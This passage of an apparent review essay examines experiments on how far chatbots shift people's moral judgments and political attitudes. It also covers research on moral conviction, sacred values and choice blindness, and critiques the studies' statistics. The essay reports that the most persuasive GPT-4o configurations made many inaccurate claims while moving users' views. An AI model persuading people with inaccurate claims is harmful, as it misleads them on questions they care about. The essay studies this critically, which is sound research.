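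Some of the reported effect sizes seem to be mistakes. For the ratings that the chatbot raised, the paper reports a Cohen's d of 1.576 just after the conversation and 2.269 two weeks later, though its abstract gives 2.069 as the largest value. These numbers look like the standard deviations of people's changes. Dividing the average changes by them gives effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.65, which fit the reported significance levels much better. The paper also reports that the effect size for the overall measure rose from 0.181 to 0.413, but the test statistics imply that it fell from about 0.49 to 0.31.

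The researchers also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because they rated the persuasive and control chatbots about equally likable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still enjoy the conversation, and it's hard to say what would make a chat about cats and dogs "convincing". Asking participants directly what the chatbot had been trying to do would have been more informative.

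Participants also said how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Their answers did not change significantly when the chatbot argued for a more lenient moral judgment, even though they rated the events as less immoral. The chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, so its arguments may not have addressed punishment. Still, someone who had thoroughly reconsidered what the teacher did with the ruler might be expected to want a lighter punishment too.

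### Changing the principle behind the verdicts

A chatbot that takes the same moral approach to one case after another might influence how people approach cases in general. To test this, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss 20 dilemmas with GPT-4o, which was given either deontological or utilitarian principles (*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*). Ordinary chatbots may also favor one approach. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on the two most famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

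Counting how often people accept a harmful act is a poor measure of utilitarian thinking, since some people may accept it simply because harm bothers them less. Lyu and colleagues therefore used *process dissociation*, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. It uses two kinds of dilemma. In an *incongruent* dilemma, such as whether to torture a suspect to find a bomb that would kill hundreds, the harm produces a better outcome overall, so it is acceptable on utilitarian grounds but not on deontological ones. In a *congruent* dilemma, such as whether to torture the suspect to recover a stolen bicycle, the harm achieves too little to justify it, so it is unacceptable on both grounds.

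The method assumes that, on any dilemma, utilitarian thinking determines a person's answer with probability *U*. When it does not, deontological thinking does so with probability *D*. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. On a congruent dilemma, either kind of thinking leads to rejection, so the chance of rejecting the harm is *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*. On an incongruent dilemma, only deontological thinking leads to rejection, so the chance is (1 − *U*) × *D*. Rearranging these expressions gives:

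*U* = share of congruent harms rejected − share of incongruent harms rejected

*D* = share of incongruent harms rejected ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose two people, Clara and David, each answer ten dilemmas of each kind.

| Invented example | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent harms rejected | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Incongruent harms rejected | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Utilitarian inclination (*U*) | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
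| Deontological inclination (*D*) | 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 | 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 |

Clara and David give equally utilitarian answers on the incongruent dilemmas, but David accepts harm almost as often when it achieves little, so concern for the outcome explains few of his answers. Clara's answers depend much more on what the harm would achieve, and she is also more reluctant to cause it.

In the first study, 124 people answered the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and then judged it again. Each person exchanged about 49 messages with the chatbot across all 20 dilemmas. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas alone again.

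Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Among those who talked with the rule-based chatbot, average deontological inclination rose from −0.23 to 0.60 on a standardised scale. Two weeks later it was 0.37, with about 70% of the increase remaining. Among those who talked with the outcome-based chatbot, average utilitarian inclination rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was 0.44 two weeks later, with about 80% of the increase remaining. In each group, the other inclination did not change significantly.

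The second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked with the rule-based chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and lower on utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75). The outcome-based chatbot raised utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) but had no significant effect on deontological inclination.

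The formula helps explain that additional effect. Suppose the rule-based chatbot convinces Clara to reject eight of the incongruent harms instead of five, while she still rejects nine of the congruent ones. Her *D* rises only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.89, but her *U* falls from 0.4 to 0.1 because she now refuses to cause harm almost regardless of the outcome.

We can't tell from these scores whether the chatbots changed how people think about morality or only their answers to these dilemmas. Participants judged each dilemma immediately after discussing it, so their scores could change if they went along with the chatbot on each case without adopting its principle. Two weeks later, they answered the same dilemmas and may have remembered their earlier conclusions. That would still be a lasting change of judgment, but a narrower one than Lyu and colleagues claim when they say people internalised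 the chatbot's arguments. New dilemmas would have better tested whether participants had changed how they think about morality.

### From dilemmas to policies

The second study did include questions the chatbots had not discussed. Participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia, abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, a near-total ban on private guns, and torture when interrogating terrorists. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they would be to vote for it, on scales from 1 to 7.

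Lyu and colleagues used these ratings to estimate *indirect effects*, which combine how far talking with the chatbot changed a moral inclination with how strongly that inclination was related to support for a policy. For the rule-based chatbot, the increase in deontological inclination was associated with less agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and a lower likelihood of voting for each of the 11. The statistically significant effects on agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 of a step, or about 4 to 9 scale points. The largest was for abortion rights. The estimate for euthanasia was 0.22, and its 95% confidence interval only just excluded zero.

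The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect on support for any policy. The researchers had expected this, because people who care mainly about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences will be. They had also expected the rule-based chatbot to make people more cautious about approving anything new that might be wrong. This would explain why support fell for both gun restrictions and torture, two policies that usually appeal to different political camps.

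The evidence linking dilemma scores to policy support is weaker than the evidence that the scores changed. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but not to moral inclinations, so deontological people may dislike these policies for other reasons, such as religion or general distrust of government. An indirect effect also does not show that people who talked with the rule-based chatbot supported the policies less overall than the control group did, and the main results do not include that comparison.

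### How much did these judgments matter to people?

Participants in the conspiracy experiments chose a theory they already believed, whereas in these moral experiments the researchers chose the cases, most of them invented. Few participants can have had a settled view on, for example, whether someone should sell a laptop to their uncle. The Hong Kong researchers selected events that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the immorality scale, so that the chatbot could move ratings in either direction. People in the pilot were also not very sure of their ratings, with average confidence ranging from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9 depending on the event.

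Tamura and colleagues measured how confident each participant was in their judgment, on a five-point scale. In the switch dilemma, the odds of a reversal were 43% lower for each extra step of confidence. The footbridge dilemma showed a similar but weaker pattern, which was not quite statistically significant. In both dilemmas, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. Participants' general trust in AI and whether they had used a language model before did not predict reversals.

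People can be confident in a verdict without holding it as a moral conviction, though, and none of these experiments asked people whether they saw their judgments as part of their core moral beliefs. People with convictions like Ben's may well have taken part in the study by Lyu and colleagues, which asked about euthanasia and abortion, but the chatbots discussed only the 20 dilemmas with them.

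## How far does it move political attitudes, including the ones people care about most?

Many people have settled views on immigration and abortion, unlike the case of the uncle's laptop, so political attitudes are a better test of whether a chatbot can change existing views. But not all of these attitudes are moral convictions, and people's ratings of a policy don't show which ones are.

### The usual size of the change

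*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 in which British adults discussed politics with 19 language models. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from about 42,000 people on 707 political issues. Participants received a random issue, such as housing costs or public sector pay, and rated their agreement with several statements about it from 0 to 100. The model then argued for a position the researchers had given it. After the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, participants rated the statements again.

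On average, people ended 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. That average includes people who already agreed with the model. Among those who had disagreed, the effect was 15.2 points, which is more relevant to someone like Ben because he only needs persuading of views he doesn't already hold. The researchers also identified the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed.

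A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect, or roughly 3 to 4 of the original 9 points. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, by contrast, belief in the conspiracy theories had not detectably recovered after two months.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight sets of instructions for the models. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Two techniques that have worked for human campaigners, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens to them.

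Models were generally more persuasive when their instructions led them to make more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of attitude change. The researchers call the number of checkable claims *information density*, and estimate that it accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested. The instructions also changed other aspects of how the models argued, so the number of claims may not be the only cause.

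The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When told to concentrate on facts, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But the inaccuracy does not seem to have made it persuasive, since another model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found much smaller effects in the United States. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people, and another with 1,819 people on how far schools and teachers should bring controversial politics into the classroom. GPT-4 tried to persuade about two thirds of the participants, while a control group read or chatted about board games. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial position, or for one side if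 the person started out neutral, as more than a quarter did. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points relative to the control group.

Some participants read a single message and others had a six-turn conversation, but neither format was clearly more persuasive. When GPT-4 offered no arguments and instead asked questions intended to help people persuade themselves, the conversation had no detectable effect on views about immigration. In the British experiments, however, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages.

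The British figure most comparable to these American ones is the 15.2 points for people who had disagreed with the model, which is roughly four to six times as large. Several differences between the studies might explain the gap. Argyle and colleagues asked broad questions, such as whether the United States should admit more immigrants, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked about the particular position the model had defended. Hackenburg and colleagues also included newer models. Argyle and colleagues chose their two topics because both divide Americans sharply, so more of their participants may have had firm views.

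Liberals in the American experiments moved further towards the conservative position on schools than on immigration. Argyle and colleagues cited earlier research suggesting that liberals' views on immigration tend to involve more moral conviction and less flexibility, which would fit this result. But they did not measure moral conviction, and they point out that GPT-4 may have produced better conservative arguments about schools than about immigration.

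*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments matched to people's moral values. The study randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o for about six exchanges or to have no conversation. GPT-4o framed its case around the values each person had rated highly in a questionnaire, such as fairness, loyalty or respect for authority. Immediately afterwards, support for transgender rights was 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations higher among those who had talked to GPT-4o, depending on the question. A week later, the effect had shrunk substantially.

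Even the immediate effect is somewhat uncertain, because 12.2% of the conversation group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people who left were mostly those who disliked the arguments, GPT-4o would look more persuasive than it was. Crabtree and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for differences between the groups, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured. They also had no group that heard arguments without the moral matching, so they cannot say how much the matching contributed.

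These averages are weak evidence about the views people care about most, because the researchers chose the issues in every case. A participant who had campaigned against euthanasia for years might have spent nine minutes discussing mortgage rates. For their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues selected ten issues with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move in either direction. That makes the effect easier to measure, but the average may include very few people who were defending a view that was important to them.

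### Do people on opposite sides react differently?

The political scientist Alexander Coppock describes a wide range of survey experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023). According to Velez and Liu's *Confronting Core Issues* (2024), his participants changed their views in the direction of the evidence, and by about the same amount, whatever they had believed at the start. This counts against the idea that people protect their views by rejecting opposing evidence, because the same argument should then affect supporters and opponents differently.

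Suppose supporters of a higher minimum wage rate the policy at 80, opponents rate it at 20, and both groups read evidence that it helps poor families. If each group's rating then rises by 5 points, to 85 and 25, both groups have responded to the evidence. But an observer might conclude that it had no effect, because the groups are still 60 points apart.

An older and more pessimistic account is *motivated reasoning*, the idea that people often reason towards the conclusion they want. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge argued in 2006 that a political topic automatically brings back the feelings a person attaches to it. Someone with strong feelings then looks for faults in opposing arguments and may finish with more reasons for the original view than before, in which case the arguments backfire. Many of the students in their experiments reported stronger views on gun control or affirmative action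 after reading passionate arguments from both sides.

Later researchers have rarely been able to reproduce such results. In experiments from 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire.

Defenders of the theory of motivated reasoning can reply that an issue in the news may not matter much to participants, and that the arguments may have been too mild to provoke anyone. There is also a measurement problem, called a *ceiling effect*, which Taber and Lodge themselves noted. The most committed people often give the highest possible rating at the start, so they cannot give a higher one later, even if an argument has hardened their view.

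People may also respond differently when they know which side an argument comes from. Coppock's experiments left out cues about the sender's group, and Argyle and colleagues think his findings apply only when strong cues of this kind are absent. But Velez and Liu point to a 2023 study by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, in which political messages were about as persuasive even when people learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed.

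Coppock's result also concerns where people start, not how much they care. Someone might rate the minimum wage at 95 and rarely think about it. The two groups in the example could move by similar amounts on average even if the few people who had devoted their lives to the issue did not move at all.

### Letting people name their own issue

Velez and Liu designed five experiments in which backfire had a fair chance of occurring. They asked Americans to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. In the first two experiments, GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, turned each answer into a one-sentence statement for the person to rate and wrote arguments about it. The last three used the later GPT-3.5. Participants in the first three experiments named issues covering 66 topics, and almost half of their answers were about abortion, health care, gun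 control, immigration or climate change.

People firmly held the positions they named. In the second experiment, 76% said they had held theirs for more than four years, and average certainty was 96 out of 100.

The table gives the results in scale points. The comparison group read only arguments for their own position in Experiments 1 and 2, and an unrelated text in the others.

| Experiment | What participants read | Result (scale points) |
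|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,782 people) | Short arguments against their position, or a mixture for and against | Agreement: no detectable change. Certainty: 0.9 lower in one of four comparisons |
| 2 (1,137 people) | The same | Agreement: no detectable change. Certainty: about 2 lower among people told to aim for accuracy |
| 3 (2,000 recruited) | A forceful but civil paragraph against their position | Agreement: 8.5 lower. Certainty: no detectable change |
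| 4 (2,017 people) | An insulting paragraph against their position | Willingness to defend it: 3.2 higher. Willingness to pay a price for it: 3.0 higher |
| 5 (1,922 people in all) | A civil paragraph | Willingness to defend it: 3.7 lower. Willingness to pay a price: no detectable change |
| 5 | An insulting paragraph | Willingness to defend it: no detectable change. Willingness to pay a price: 3.3 higher |

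In the first experiment, participants read four arguments and wrote down their thoughts about each. Some were told to set their feelings aside and judge whether the arguments were true, and others to think about how the arguments fitted their existing beliefs. In line with motivated reasoning, participants dismissed or disparaged about 25% of the arguments against their position and 9% of the arguments for it. But they did not become more extreme or more certain.

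Before anyone read an argument, participants' average certainty was 97 out of 100, and 71% had chosen exactly 100. The first experiment could therefore have detected a fall in certainty, but it had little chance of detecting backfire, in which an argument makes people more certain.

### Strong and weak attitudes in the same people

In the second experiment, Velez and Liu also had participants choose, from a list of ten, an issue they followed but had no strong opinion about. They measured participants' certainty about both issues with seven questions, on a scale from 1 to 9. A week later, participants read arguments about each issue. Because the same people read about both, differences between strong and weak attitudes cannot come from differences between the kinds of people who hold them.

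| Change in certainty, compared with reading only supportive arguments (steps on the 1–9 scale) | Most important issue | Less important issue |
|---|---|---|
| Told to aim for accuracy, read only opposing arguments | −0.17 | −0.52 |
| Told to aim for accuracy, read a mixture | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| Told to think about their existing beliefs, read only opposing arguments | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Told to think about their existing beliefs, read a mixture | −0.05 | −0.10 |

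When people aimed for accuracy, opposing arguments lowered their certainty about three times as much on the less important issue as on the more important one. When they were thinking about their existing beliefs, there was no sign of such a gap. The estimates for the less important issue are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.15 of a step, so the gap in the first row is only about twice its standard error.

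The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured in steps or standard deviations, as in the invented example of the moon landing and euthanasia. Before the experiment, certainty about people's most important issue had a standard deviation of 0.88 steps, because nearly everyone was very sure. For the less important issue, it was 1.96 steps. Dividing the changes in the first row by these figures gives 0.19 and 0.27 standard deviations, so by this measure certainty about the less important issue moved only 1.4 times as far.

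Another problem is that the comparison group read supportive arguments. On the less important issue, people started with an average certainty of 5.8 out of 9, which left these arguments more room to raise it than on the most important issue, where the average was already 8.4. Part of the larger gap for weak attitudes could therefore come from supportive arguments making people more certain. A comparison group that read about something else would have shown whether this happened.

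Agreement followed a similar pattern. Among people aiming for accuracy, a mixture of arguments lowered agreement on the less important issue by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreement on the most important issue did not detectably change. Views that people care about may be harder to move, but Experiment 2 provides only modest evidence for this.

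Importance made a much larger difference to how people judged the arguments. Participants rated the strength of all eight arguments about each issue from 1 (very weak) to 7 (very strong). On their most important issue, they rated arguments for their own position 2.7 points higher than arguments against it. On the less important issue, the gap was about half a point.

An evaluator who asked Ben to grade a model's case for euthanasia might therefore learn more about Ben's existing view than about the quality of the case. But a low grade would not necessarily mean that he was biased. People who have thought about an issue for years may hold their view because they found the arguments for it stronger, and an evaluator cannot distinguish that from prejudice using the ratings alone.

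### Civil arguments and insults

In the third experiment, the model's instructions called for a "passionate rebuttal", and it wrote a full paragraph of strong but polite disagreement. People who read it agreed with their own position 8.5 points less than people who read an unrelated text. That is close to the British average of 9.4 points, even though these participants had picked the issue themselves. The most politically knowledgeable participants moved the most. Motivated reasoning predicts the opposite, because they should be the best at thinking of objections.

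Many participants in this experiment may have cared less about their issue than those in the other experiments did. Velez and Liu used a different survey company, which had known problems with inattentive participants. In the group that read the unrelated text, 68% gave the highest rating for agreement, compared with at least 85% at the start of each of the other four experiments. The seven-question measure of certainty did not change. Some people may have decided that they had stated their position too broadly, while remaining just as sure of a narrower version.

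To detect backfire, Velez and Liu still needed a scale on which committed people had room to move up. They tested several new measures on 338 people and chose two. One measures how willing people are to defend their position in settings such as a live interview or a speech on a university campus. The other, which they call attitude extremity, measures what people would endure for it, such as losing a friend or going to jail. In the fourth experiment, about 87% of participants gave the highest rating for agreement, but among those who read the unrelated text, only 13% reached the top of the willingness scale and fewer than 1% reached the top of the extremity scale.

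They also made the arguments hostile by instructing the model to be emotional and to directly attack what the person had said. Someone who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was "time to stop expecting handouts". In Experiment 4, such attacks raised scores on both new scales by about 3 points.

The fifth experiment compared civil and hostile arguments directly. Hostile arguments again raised the price people said they would pay, by 3.3 points, but this time did not make people more willing to defend their position. Civil arguments made people 3.7 points less willing to defend it and had no detectable effect on the price.

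Velez and Liu conclude that only the hostile arguments caused backfire. Their two experiments provide reasonable evidence that hostility can strengthen people's commitment, but the contrast with civil arguments is less clear than that conclusion suggests. In Experiment 5, the civil argument also raised the price people would pay, by an estimated 1.5 points. The estimates for the civil and hostile arguments each have a margin of error of more than 2 points, so the true effects could be the same. The contrast is clearer for willingness to defend the position, which the civil argument lowered and the hostile one did not. However, the hostile argument caused no backfire on that measure.

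The new scales also measure something different from agreement. A person who has just read that their idea is absurd may be angry enough to say they would go to jail for it, without having become any more convinced that it is right. Velez and Liu suggest that people may respond to hostility with hostility. Experiments 4 and 5 measured responses on the new scales instead of measuring agreement, so we cannot tell from them whether the insults also made anyone doubt their position.

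Chatbots do not normally insult users, so this kind of backfire should cause little trouble for an evaluator using the endorsement test. Tone would still matter when comparing models, since people might reject a blunt model's verdict but accept it when a tactful model makes the same argument.

The experiments may also understate how far current models could move people on issues like these. They used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are far less capable than today's models, and participants read the messages without being able to reply. In the British experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were considerably more persuasive in conversation than in a single message.

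Finally, the five experiments did not measure moral conviction, and importance is not a substitute for that measure. Velez and Liu gave their participants the example of believing that the government should increase farm subsidies to help farmers. A farmer who named that issue because the farm would fail without the money would have counted as having a strong attitude, just as Ben would have if he had named euthanasia.

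## Do moral conviction and protected values make people harder to persuade?

A farmer may care about subsidies as much as Ben cares about euthanasia. In the conspiracy dialogues, people's belief fell somewhat less for theories they called important, and Velez and Liu found modest signs of the same pattern for political issues. Psychologists who study moral conviction think that seeing an issue as a matter of right and wrong makes people harder to influence, even compared with others who care just as much and are just as sure.

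To test this claim, researchers have to measure moral conviction separately from other kinds of strong attitude. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, give the example of someone who finds eating insects revolting. That attitude is extreme, meaning far from neutral, and the person may also consider it important never to eat an insect, but they need not think it immoral for others to do so. Researchers therefore ask separate questions about conviction, importance and certainty, then check whether conviction still predicts resistance after controlling for the other two.

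There are reasons to expect moral conviction to make people harder to persuade. In a combined analysis of 21 issues, Skitka and colleagues report that people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid in all times and places (0.44). People also seem to rely less on authorities when their convictions are at stake. After a 2006 US Supreme Court ruling on physician-assisted suicide, people's reactions depended on the strength of their moral conviction about the issue, not on their earlier opinion of the court. Someone who reacts this way won't change their mind about assisted suicide just because a judge, a philosopher or a chatbot disagrees.

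But people can change their minds about things they regard as facts. Anna thinks it is a fact that NASA faked the moon landing, and evidence has weakened similar beliefs in many people. Ben may be harder to persuade because it is less clear what would count as evidence against his view.

People with strong convictions may also avoid opposing arguments altogether. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) argues that people who see an issue in strongly moral terms tend to be very confident about it and unwilling to look for information that might correct them. Persuasion experiments mostly don't measure this resistance, because they show every participant the argument.

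### Standing up to a majority

Aramovich and colleagues tested whether moral conviction helps people resist group pressure. They recruited psychology students who opposed using "stress techniques", such as waterboarding and sleep deprivation, on suspected terrorists. The students had already rated their opposition, its importance to them, their certainty about it, and how far it reflected their moral and religious beliefs.

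Each student sat at a computer and believed that they were about to discuss the issue with four others. The others' opinions, which the researchers had invented, appeared one at a time, and the student always answered last. In one version, all four supported the techniques. In the other, one of the four slightly opposed them. The student gave an opinion to the group and then, after apparently disconnecting, gave a private one.

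The analysis included 163 students. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), their average rating went from −2.28 before the experiment to −0.20 in front of the group and −0.23 in private. That is a change of about 35 points on a 100-point scale. In front of the group, four in five students expressed less opposition than they had at first, and 2% expressed more.

Students with stronger moral convictions conformed less, even after the researchers controlled for importance, certainty and religious conviction. But the difference was fairly small, judging by the published correlations. With the other measures held equal, a student one standard deviation higher in moral conviction ended up about a third of a step more opposed to torture, while the average student moved two steps. The difference is little more than half as large when adjusted only for students' initial opposition.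 It grows mainly after also adjusting for religious conviction, because students who based their view on religion tended to end up slightly more supportive of torture.

Novak and Skitka cite this experiment as evidence that moral convictions are "relatively uninfluenced by fellow group members". "Less influenced" would be more accurate, because the average student had a moral conviction score of 3.7 out of 5, close to "much", so most of those who gave way almost certainly cared at least somewhat about the morality of torture.

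Some of the change may have been regression to the mean, since the researchers selected students who opposed torture, and no group saw neutral opinions. The private answers may also overstate how many students changed their minds, because students gave them moments after stating a position publicly and some may have wanted to be consistent.

The invented group members also gave no arguments, which matters more for the endorsement test. Aramovich and colleagues expected conviction to protect people because it should weaken the two usual reasons for conforming, which are wanting to be accepted and assuming the majority knows best. A chatbot that argues with Ben in private doesn't offer him acceptance by his peers, but it does give him reasons to consider. Someone who easily ignores a majority could therefore still be open to a good argument.

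A more recent experiment gives a better idea of how much other people's verdicts can change moral judgments without any arguments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 135 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Each of the 2,159 participants judged two disputes and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, while a control group did an unrelated task. All participants then judged the same two disputes again.

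In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident. Among people who saw how divided the Reddit users were, the figure was 15.9%. Learning others' opinions also made some people more confident, particularly when those others agreed with them.

Most people in this experiment did not weaken their judgments, even though they had no personal stake in the disputes. In the torture experiment, the students believed they were about to meet the people who disagreed with them, and most gave way on an issue that many of them saw in moral terms. The two experiments used different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the social setting can matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues measured confidence but not moral conviction, so their results do not show whether conviction would have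 made a difference.

### Does the moral label itself matter?

The torture experiment is also limited because researchers cannot randomly assign moral convictions to students. Students with stronger convictions may have thought more about torture or had friends who also opposed it, and the control questions might not have captured those differences.

Luttrell, Petty and colleagues (2016) got around this problem in *Making It Moral* by leading some participants to see an attitude they already held as based on morality, and others to see it as based on something else. In two experiments, participants led to see their attitude as moral changed it less after reading a persuasive message. The difference did not seem to depend on other measures of attitude strength.

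This is better evidence that moral conviction itself causes resistance, because participants received the moral label at random. It also suggests that part of the resistance comes from how people think about their own attitude, not only from their reasons for it. If an evaluator introduced a question to Ben as a test of his deepest moral principles, the introduction alone might make him less willing to reconsider. However, a label someone has just received in an experiment may work differently from a conviction they have held for twenty years.

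Novak and Skitka looked at what people's moral convictions mean to them. A conviction might express *social identity*, a person's sense of belonging to a group, or *personal identity*, their sense of who they are as an individual. Ben might oppose euthanasia partly because people in his church do, or because he could not respect himself if he supported it.

In the first of Novak and Skitka's three studies, 320 American students answered questions about same-sex marriage, carrying concealed guns and the death penalty. For each issue, they rated how far their attitude reflected their personal identity (such as "the real me") and their social identity (such as their desire to avoid rejection by people important to them). Attitudes that reflected either kind of identity tended to involve more moral conviction. But when Novak and Skitka analyzed both kinds together, only personal identity predicted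 conviction. Conviction was about 0.6 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in personal identity on all three issues, while the figure for social identity was close to zero.

The same pattern appeared in a second study with 364 students and in a third with 300 people from the United States and India. If moral convictions mainly express personal identity, that could help explain why group pressure has less effect on them. It might also make them hard to change through argument, because giving one up could feel like becoming a different person. But these studies did not test persuasion. They were also correlational, so people may instead come to see an attitude as part of themselves because they already think it is morally right.

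### Values that are not for sale

Protected values suggest a different kind of resistance. If Ben opposes euthanasia because of an absolute rule of the kind Baron and Spranca described, telling him that a new law would spare ten thousand patients from suffering rather than one hundred should make little difference.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues call weighing a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as money, a *taboo trade-off*. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for an operation that would save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants disapproved of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy in the end. When the choice was between saving one boy and saving another, which Tetlock calls a *tragic trade-off*,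 they thought better of an administrator who took a long time.

People who think it is wrong even to consider a trade-off may be offended when a model weighs its pros and cons. For example, someone might stop listening once a chatbot mentions what end-of-life care costs a hospital, even if the chatbot also had an argument they would have found persuasive.

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals in which their own side gave up something many of them considered sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions of the deal added a material benefit, such as financial aid. Among people who considered the issue sacred, adding the benefit increased violent opposition to the deal. That opposition decreased when the other side instead made a symbolic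 sacrifice of its own sacred values.

The researchers got this apparent backfire by offering participants a deal, rather than by arguing that their values were mistaken. A settler could be furious at an offer of money for land and still listen to a religious argument that giving up the land was permissible. Opposition also fell when the other side made a symbolic sacrifice, which shows that people with sacred values can respond to what the other side does. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against trying to buy people's agreement, but weaker evidence that moral arguments will fail.

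### How absolute are these values?

People may also call a value absolute without having thought of any exceptions. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, challenged people with counterexamples to values they had said should never be traded. Suppose someone says we should never cut down rainforest, no matter how great the benefit. An experimenter could ask whether clearing one small patch would be acceptable to stop a disease that would kill millions. After thinking about such counterexamples, many participants relaxed values they had called absolute. They were also more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely.

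Ben might give up his "always" after a few minutes of careful questioning, which a language model should be able to provide. But he might accept euthanasia for a patient who is certain to die within the hour in unbearable pain, and still oppose every law that any country has proposed. An experimenter would record a large change if she asked only whether his value was absolute, but no change if she asked how he would vote.

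Hall, Johansson and Strandberg found a more surprising kind of flexibility in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park in Sweden to fill in a questionnaire about morality. Half rated general principles, such as whether society should put people's welfare before their personal integrity. The others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Everyone rated their agreement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

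The questionnaire used a magic trick to reverse some of the statements after participants had rated them. The original statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing the reversed versions. The experimenter then asked participants to turn back, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three statements had been reversed, so someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email would now appear to have agreed that they should be allowed to.

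This is a test of *choice blindness*, which means failing to notice that the outcome of a choice is not what one chose. Participants noticed only about half of the reversals, even when Hall and colleagues counted cases where people said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original position at least once. Three raters who did not know the participants' original answers judged which side each explanation supported.

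The trick moved participants' answers by an average of 4.4 steps on the nine-point scale, so they had not simply been indifferent to the statements they failed to correct. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal, but even those who had chosen the very end of the scale missed 31% of the time. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing than anyone else.

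Hall and colleagues asked how strong people's moral opinions were in general, which may be why that last result seems to contradict the research on moral conviction. Skitka and colleagues argue that researchers have to ask about each issue separately. A person may have strong moral opinions about abortion and animal testing but have thought little about email surveillance. Among politically active people, those who rated current issues were more likely to notice a reversal immediately than those who rated general principles, which suggests that involvement with a particular issue may help people notice.

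The experiment by Hall and colleagues shows that people can give sincere and coherent reasons for a moral position they rejected a few minutes earlier. It doesn't show that they would have given in to an argument, because nobody was disagreeing with them and, as far as they knew, they were defending their own opinion. If moral convictions express personal identity, people have little reason to resist a view that already seems to be theirs. Participants were told about the trick at the end, so we don't know whether any of the new opinions would have lasted.

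### Chatbots on kidneys, free trade and meat

A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that tested whether moral conviction makes people harder for an AI to persuade. Researchers would need to measure conviction before the conversation, then compare how much people with strong and weak convictions changed their views. The closest evidence comes from experiments on topics that many people probably see as moral issues.

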